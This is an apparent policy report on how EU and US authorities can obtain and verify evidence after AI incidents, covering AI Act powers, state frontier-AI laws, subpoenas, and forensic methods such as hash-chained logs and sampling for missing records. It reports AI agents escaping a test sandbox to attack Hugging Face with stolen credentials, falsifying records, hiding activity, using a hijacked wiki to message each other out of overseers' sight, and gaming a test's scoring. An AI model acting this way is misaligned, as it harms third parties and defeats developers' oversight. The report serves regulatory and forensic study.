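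What an authority can learn after an incident depends on the logs. The 2024 Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Microsoft's identity system keeps agents' logs for a much shorter period by default. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems. Other logs must be useful for purposes such as identifying risks, and a provider could probably meet that requirement without storing the full text in the model's context when it acted. An authority can obtain logs from the provider through a reasoned request, but only those the provider controls.

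Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, including remote access where appropriate and subject to security safeguards. An authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons and needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, but they could slow an investigation when the fault is in ordinary software, as it partly was in the dental clinics' case.

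### Incidents involving general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no number of days, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed, does. Signatories agree to make a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They also agree to keep their incident records for at least five years.

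The Code also requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks and review their safety frameworks, but its reporting commitment covers only serious incidents (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). It states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against filing.

The developer chooses what to put in a report, but the Commission can request more under Article 91 (European Commission, *Article 91*). It can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information necessary to assess whether the developer complies. After an incident, this could include transcripts, staff messages and security alerts. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. Lawyers can reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible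 if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The AI Office can also test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may do this to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

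Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, the Commission may demand the weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it, and may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to stop logging its visits, so that the developer cannot see what the evaluators are testing. The METR and Redwood investigators had no comparable access at OpenAI.

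Even so, these powers are better suited to evaluating a model than to reconstructing an incident. Article 92 gives access to the model, so the Commission would mostly have to get old transcripts and server logs through information requests, which leave the developer's staff to run the searches. Such searches missed most of the relevant agents in OpenAI's first dataset. Neither article provides for staff interviews or office inspections, although the Commission can inspect the premises of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The articles also don't require a developer to preserve evidence before a request arrives.

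A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can, by simple majority, issue a "qualified alert" about a model to the European Commission, which can respond by requesting information, evaluating the model or requesting corrective measures. With the approval of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information for the panel's own work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission's membership list includes Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators, but it has to consider any contracts they had with the developer in the previous 12 months, so it would have to weigh METR's recent agreement with OpenAI before appointing Wijk to evaluate an OpenAI model.

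The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include ignoring an information request, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and refusing access to a model. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The power to fine is an improvement on a voluntary investigation, where a company that supplies an incomplete dataset risks little more than embarrassment. But the Commission still needs a second source, such as the victim's records, to discover that an answer was incomplete.

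Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures much earlier, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an infringement on initial review.

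### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Herbosch is on the scientific panel.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, instead thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the main model was an unreleased prototype in an internal test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping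 before release. The gap is serious because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release.

This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model behind the remaining agents. If the model was on the EU market in early July, OpenAI already had Article 55 duties for it. It would be strange if those duties lapsed whenever the company ran the same model in a test. But regulators could not use this reasoning for an incident that involved only a prototype.

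Other lawyers think the Act can apply to some models that never leave the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. In *Are you a GPAI model provider?*, the law firm Weil explains one reason. Under the Act's recitals and the Commission's guidance, a model used only internally is exempt if it is not essential to providing a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to run part of its public service could fail that test.

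*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety group Apollo Research, sets out four ways the Act could cover internal use, along with the objections. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting only work done before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, whether the prototype was exempt would depend on whether OpenAI staff were already using it for other work when the test began. OpenAI's redactions make that hard for outsiders to tell.

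Another possible answer to Küsters is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that term fits an escape to Hugging Face's servers poorly. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside one.

The harm also has to be serious enough. Agents downloaded private code and used stolen credentials, which might count as serious harm to property, but no court has settled where the threshold is. The Code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits the facts much better, but a voluntary code cannot widen a legal duty. If the harm was serious enough, OpenAI probably had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident. The case for a duty to report the prototype's part is weaker.

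OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows how much this uncertainty leaves to the developer. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found the activity and that OpenAI then filed a formal report, although nobody had shown measurable harm. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a separate security incident, known as RubyGems, when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

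Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Even with a clearer threshold, a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, as the wiki case shows.

### What the Commission did next

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office could not compel either company to answer until its formal powers began on 2 August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes that date as the change from informal engagement to compulsion.

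Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has not named the recipients, and the article relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) for the companies' names. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

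By asking about test environments, the Commission appears to assume that the research exemption does not prevent it from examining how a developer contains models during testing, at least when the developer also has models on the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page gives this some support. Under the rules it describes, a developer has to inform the Commission once it knows that a model it is building belongs in the most advanced category, so at least one duty can begin before release. However, that duty concerns the existence of a model and does not establish that an incident in testing is reportable.

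The steps made public so far go no further than information requests. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office could evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol under Article 92 and demand employee-level access to it. It could try to do the same with the prototype, but OpenAI could invoke the research exemption. OpenAI would also have to explain whether anyone can still decrypt the model. The Commission could also ask OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, or open proceedings that lead to a fine. The power to fine began in August, so it is unclear whether it covers a late or missing report in July. That uncertainty would not apply to a false answer to a request sent after 2 August.

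No independent investigation followed automatically because the Act does not provide for one. A developer must describe its corrective measures in its report, but the AI Office does not have to test that account or appoint anyone else to do so. Under Article 92, the office "may" evaluate a model to assess compliance or systemic risk, which may not require fully reconstructing one event. The office also has limited capacity, with just over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

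Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified service. He asks the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents that occur in testing before release, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. The Commission could do this fairly quickly, but better reporting alone would not require the AI Office to investigate.

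## What can American authorities demand after an incident?

American authorities can demand a short report after a very severe AI incident, but state AI laws give them no clear right to examine the developer's records or run its models. For that, they need the developer's cooperation or a subpoena issued under more general law. Of the three state laws that require incident reports, only California's is in force in December 2026. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

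### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. They cover "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the definition depends on the computing power used in training, an unreleased prototype can qualify, which avoids most of the European argument about whether the law covers a model still in testing. The harder question in the United States is how much harm an incident has to cause for these laws to cover it.

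Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
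3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. A thief could copy a model's weights without triggering a mandatory report if nobody was hurt. An escaped model that did $900 million of damage might not trigger one either, unless it had deceived its developer.

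| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
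| Incident evidence the developer must keep | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| What the office sees | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | The same; the office can also make rules | The same, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

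California and Illinois also give developers only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general enforces the state's fines, which apply to large developers (O’Melveny).

The deadlines start at slightly different moments. California's begins when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company that noticed an odd event in May might argue that its deadline ran from July, when it established that the event qualified. In New York, the 72 hours can run from a developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. But the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever the developer reasonably believes there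 has been an incident. Illinois also uses reasonable belief. That test is better for regulators because they can check it against what staff knew at the time, though they would need the staff's messages to do so.

The laws require little information in these reports. SB 53's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Illinois requires much the same. Under both laws, a developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, but unlike the EU's code of practice, neither requires a final report with a root-cause analysis.

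Members of the public can report incidents too, though the agencies have to review only the developers' reports. Public-records laws in California and Illinois exempt the developers' reports, so the public will get anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois. Officials can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

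Large developers must also send state offices summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page sets out this duty for California. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous prototype before an incident. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to share risk assessments, without setting minimum requirements for them, gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

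The other source is employees. An office may learn that a report was incomplete only because an employee contradicts the company's account. California and Illinois protect certain staff who report serious risks, and Illinois will also require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below California's threshold

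Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the four categories clearly didn't apply, because nobody died or suffered injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, deception, is harder to rule out. SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and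 Llerena think the incident arguably meets this part of the legal test.

In July, they were less sure whether the agents had used deception at all. The METR and Redwood findings on concealment and falsified records, published in late August after Snow's statement, make deception much easier to argue. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scoring system, which may not count as one of its "controls or monitoring", and that the falsifications never reached the logs its monitors see.

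The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both. But someone would also have to show that the episode made mass casualties or $1 billion of damage materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena think the link to harm on that scale is too remote, because the damage to Hugging Face was limited. Snow's conclusion was therefore reasonable given what was public at the time, though the August findings were a good reason to revisit it.

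The conditions are also circular, because officials need details of the agents' behaviour to judge whether an incident was reportable, but the developer only has to provide those details if it was. In practice the developer makes the first judgement and often the only one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the shared definition.

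A mandatory report might not have added much in this case. OpenAI staff connected the attack to their own agents on 19 and 20 July, so a report would have been due in early August. By then OpenAI had published more than the date and short statement that SB 53 requires. The law would be more useful if a company did not want to disclose an incident.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Lowering the threshold is the obvious amendment. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of weight theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and of events that reveal unexpected dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They argue that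 covering a wider range of incidents is manageable because the existing reports are so short.

### Reports without investigations

A lower threshold would bring in more reports, but it would not address LaRoche's objection that the laws don't specify what investigation follows a report or what evidence the developer must keep. The Illinois law does require developers to keep some documents written for regulators and the public. They must keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish, and must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. But the law does not mention transcripts, tool-call logs or a copy of the model involved in the incident.

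The lack of a duty to preserve evidence matters most in the first few days after an incident. A California developer could file its report within the 15-day deadline but after logs kept for only seven days had been deleted. It could also retire the model. Even if the Hugging Face incident had been reportable, SB 53's reporting section would not have required OpenAI to keep a copy of its prototype.

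*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam for rules on halting a dangerous system. Seven contained binding requirements to be able to stop one, and none fully specified what the operator must preserve afterwards.

Other American law partly fills the gap. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and destroying records to obstruct an investigation can be a crime. After an attack as public as the one on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to keep everything. These rules work less well for an incident that only the developer knows about, because the developer decides whether a lawsuit is likely. They also don't help if the company never made the logs.

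Illinois also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This may discourage a company from playing down an incident in its report. But officials have to prove that a statement was misleading, probably with the same records that the law doesn't require anyone to keep.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. That power to verify is weak for incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review each incident report, but the law's reporting section gives it no power to request a transcript, interview an engineer or send in an expert. *Trust but Verify* lists getting enough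 information about serious incidents to the government among the work California still has to do.

New York may be able to do more without a new law, because its office can issue regulations as well as enforce the act. Regulations could perhaps require a longer report covering how the developer detected the incident, how long it took to respond, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena want all three questions answered. They also argue that agencies need investigative powers, since officials often can't know which details they need until after a serious event. It is less certain that a regulation could create such powers if the act does not.

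### What audits would add

Of the three states, only Illinois will require outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that certified auditors and settled methods did not yet exist.

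New York and California considered similar audit requirements and dropped them. California legislators removed audits, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53 to address opposition, according to a State Assembly analysis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that New York also dropped audits, and that its final law only requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

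The Illinois auditor will have better access than most outsiders get. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year some reason to be lenient.

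The audit is also a poor substitute for an incident investigation. It covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor can still examine incidents indirectly, because developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to incidents, and must follow what they wrote. If a company promised in its framework to preserve all logs within an hour of a security alert, an auditor could pick an alert and check whether the company did so.

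That depends on the framework containing a specific promise. The NYU centre points out that the audit tests whether a company kept its own commitments, not whether they were adequate. It quotes one commitment that no auditor could meaningfully check: "we may also solicit external expert input". An annual audit may also come too late, because an auditor who visits in December to examine a February incident will find only the evidence the company chose to keep.

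State officials will then see less than the auditor did. The developer sends them a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the law exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public disclosure, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably try to subpoena one, since the developer has to retain it.

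California's legislature passed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in August 2026, according to LaRoche. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices. These designs would help with the shortage of qualified auditors and with checking their independence, but neither includes a power to investigate incidents. Connecticut has chosen a voluntary pilot, which can build experience with verification, but a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

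### What a subpoena adds

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. Alabama is not one of the three states with a frontier reporting law, which shows that a state can demand evidence without deciding whether an event was a "critical safety incident". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation into the hack. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records but got little, according to Mission Local.

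A company can decline a letter, but if it refuses a subpoena, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal. The terms OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood don't bind a state either. An attorney general could, for example, seek:

- messages among the responders who advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test
- records of the message boards that agents had used during training since May
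- the data behind OpenAI's statement that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour
- testimony from the staff who selected the transcripts for the outside investigators.

The agreement excluded most of these subjects or left them outside the review period. They are relevant to what OpenAI knew before the attack, and transcripts of the agents' behaviour cannot establish that.

A subpoena has to relate to a law that the attorney general can enforce, such as a ban on deceiving consumers, and the company can ask a court to narrow the request. The company's staff or lawyers normally run the searches, so a badly chosen search term can leave out important records, as happened with OpenAI's first set of transcripts. An ordinary demand for documents also does not let the state rerun an incident, because investigators would need the model, the original test environment and people who know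 how to use them.

Some of the most useful documents may be privileged. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and companies often argue that such work is confidential because it was prepared for litigation. Courts sometimes reject that argument. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about the bank's data breach. Capital One's lawyers had arranged the work, but the court thought the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. A state that wanted CrowdStrike's findings could argue the same about OpenAI.

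Unlike a safety investigator, an attorney general is looking for a violation of the law, and may settle the case once there is enough evidence, without explaining why the AI agents acted as they did. The state's files may stay confidential unless it sues.

Federal prosecutors have strong powers to compel evidence, but they may struggle to identify a crime to charge. Fischer and Presta note that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, and prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent because it is not a person. The Justice Department's December memorandum may still influence how prosecutors treat a company with poor records.

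### Federal requests and a federal bill

The federal government has so far relied mostly on requests. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it was testing, including the 20 visa applications. According to Hoefer, Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers "must immediately disclose" such events and called on them to repair the damage promptly.

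Despite the word "must", this was a political demand. A company that delays has not clearly broken any federal law, and the demand doesn't give officials a right to inspect its records. Companies still have good reasons to cooperate, since the government is both a customer and a potential regulator. A few days after the demand, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

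Faster disclosure also depends on faster detection. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, compared with the few days that a strict duty to report on discovery would have saved.

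NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guide on control incidents the day after the task force's first formal meeting. It covers much of what LaRoche finds missing from state law. The agencies recommend that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did, analyse the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They also set up channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses. All of this is voluntary, unlike the thin reports that the three states require.

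State law may offer a way to make federal guidance on incident reporting enforceable. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to its own reporting rules if the federal reporting standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and failing to meet it becomes a violation of state law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces a similar provision in New York's law. Illinois has one too, but adds the condition that the federal standard require independent audits. A voluntary guide probably wouldn't qualify as it stands, but a later version with firm reporting deadlines might, at least in California and New York. Its rules on logs and evidence could then become enforceable against developers that chose to follow it.

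Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a more direct proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. As introduced, the bill would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to weights, deception that subverts a developer's controls, and loss of control of a model would each count, even if nobody was harmed. The Hugging Face incident would very likely have qualified as a loss of control.

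The bill would also require annual independent audits of large developers. The very largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. If that organisation saw signs of an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the government. The commerce secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

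Yet the bill as introduced grants no power to subpoena documents or investigate an incident. The required report would contain little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, although later regulations could require more. The secretary could shut down a model in an emergency but would gain no new power to compel its developer to hand over the transcripts.

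The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, including the three state laws. It exempts laws of general application, so attorneys general could probably still use consumer protection law to issue subpoenas like Alabama's.

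## How can outsiders tell whether records are genuine and complete?

Investigators who obtain records by subpoena, formal request or invitation still have to determine whether anyone has altered them and whether any are missing. They are much more likely to succeed if someone saved the evidence early and if some of it is outside the developer's control.

### What to save first

Digital forensics has a long-standing rule that investigators first collect the evidence that disappears fastest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems in an ordered list of nine kinds of evidence. The table applies their order to the invented case in which a software company's agent deleted a dental clinic chain's database.

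| Evidence, most fragile first | What destroys it | What the software company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | The next request | Very little with current tools |
| The full text in front of the model | The end of the request | Log it whenever the software calls the model |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Arrival at their destination | Keep a traffic recorder running |
| Memory of the machine that runs the agent | A restart | Copy it before restarting |
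| Logs | Scheduled deletion | Suspend the schedule and export them |
| Documents the agent searches | Ordinary editing | Take a dated snapshot |
| The agent's saved memory and action records | Later runs | Take a dated snapshot |
| Weights | An update or retirement of the model | Ask the developer to keep the exact version |
| Training data | Little, but only the developer has it | Ask the developer to keep it |

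The company can save the evidence in the first three rows only if it was recording that evidence before the deletion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their order on a collection of real investigations, and a company should adjust the order to suit its own systems. For example, if the agent's action records expire tonight and nobody has edited the document store for months, the company should save the action records first.

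Stopping the harm comes first, but some ways of stopping it destroy less evidence than others. If the software company blocks the agent's access to the databases, the deletions end without erasing the machine's memory, as switching the machine off would. Repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI erased its agents' earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the system that hosted it (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026, under "Message board is wiped and rebuilt"). EU law partly addresses this for high-risk systems through the Article 73 duty to warn the authorities first.

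Once someone has saved the evidence, the investigators need a chain of custody, a record of who held each item and what they did to it. In the clinics' case, an entry might state that an engineer exported the agent's log for 2 March at 10:20, computed its hash, or digital fingerprint, and gave a copy to two investigators, who computed the same hash from it. The entry should also include the engineer's search terms and filters, because a perfectly preserved file can still omit most of what happened. With such a record, the outside investigators would not have had to ask OpenAI's staff some of their questions. If investigators later join fragments or convert a file, they should work on a copy and record those steps too.

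The clinic chain has much less to save. It can keep the chat with its timestamps, note the model's name and version if the service displays them, and ask the developer early to preserve that version. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial assistant, the regulator saves transcripts and the reported version, then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

### Hash-chained logs and timestamps

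Each new entry in a hash-chained log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The example log below, for the clinics' case, uses invented, shortened fingerprints (real ones usually have 64 characters).

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05 Clinic asks the agent to clear duplicate bookings | none | a41c |
| 2 | 14:07 Agent sends a command to delete the database | a41c | 7be2 |
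| 3 | 14:08 Database reports that the deletion is complete | 7be2 | c90d |

The system computes each fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint. Suppose an employee rewrites entry 1 so that the clinic appears to ask for a full deletion. The fingerprint of entry 1 changes, but entry 2 still contains a41c, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The employee can hide it by recalculating entries 2 and 3 as well. The chain is then consistent, but it ends in a different fingerprint, such as e37a. To detect the change, an investigator needs a separately kept copy of the original final fingerprint, c90d.

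To get a trusted timestamp, the company sends the final fingerprint, c90d, to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. The company does not have to show the service the log itself. A signature at 14:10 shows that the three entries existed in exactly this form by then. However, the employee could have rewritten entry 1 at 14:09 without leaving a trace, so the interval between timestamps matters. If the company gets a timestamp every minute, a person has very little time to invent a story, though an AI agent might need only seconds.

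A redacted log no longer matches its original fingerprint, which makes it harder to verify. A company can prepare for this by fingerprinting each part of an entry separately, with random data added so that nobody can guess a short redacted part by trial and error. Outsiders can then check the parts they receive against the original chain of fingerprints.

None of this shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. A hash chain would preserve the software company's misleading "confirmed: yes" entry. An agent that can write to the log could also insert a false entry before the system computes the fingerprint. Since Wijk and colleagues found entries that agents had falsified, the recording system should run where the agent cannot reach it.

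A chain also cannot prove that the system recorded every event. The engineer's session the day before, with its false remark about a test copy, was never entered in this log, so its absence breaks no link. The company could also remove entry 3 and hand over the first two entries as a valid chain. A timestamp on c90d would reveal that removal, but it would not reveal the missing session.

### Estimating how much is missing

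Investigators can estimate how complete a set of records is by drawing events at random from another source and looking for each one. Suppose they draw 100 events and find all 100 in the records the company supplied. If a share *m* of all events were missing, the chance of finding any one random event would be 1 − *m*, and the chance of finding all 100 would be (1 − *m*)^100. Setting that chance to 5% gives

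*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%.

If investigators check a random sample of 100 events and find that none are missing from the records, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 3%. If more than that were missing, they would find no gaps in such a sample less than 5% of the time. With no gaps, the bound falls to about 1% for 300 events and 0.3% for 1,000. A single missing event in a sample of 100 raises it to about 4.7%. METR and Redwood found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, so their result is consistent with a larger missing share.

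In a log of a million events, even 3% would allow for about 30,000 missing ones. The calculation also works much better for accidental gaps than for deliberate ones. If someone had removed the ten most damaging events from that million, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. Investigators should draw a separate sample from the events that matter most, such as every command sent with administrator rights in the hours around the deletion. If there are only a few hundred of those, investigators can check every one.

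The calculation fails if the company chooses which sessions the investigators can sample. Suppose the software company's agent ran 1,200 sessions in March, and the company leaves 200 out of both the list of sessions and the records it supplies. The investigators draw 100 sessions from the list, find all of them in the records, and conclude that at most 3% are missing. That limit is correct for the 1,000 sessions on the list, but about 17% of all the March sessions are missing.

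A better pool comes from a system that the company did not use to select the records, preferably one run by another organisation. The cloud host's billing data, for example, might list every session, including those missing from the company's list. The investigators' test at OpenAI partly met this standard, because a message could remain on the board when the transcript behind it was missing. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the test would have missed any event absent from both.

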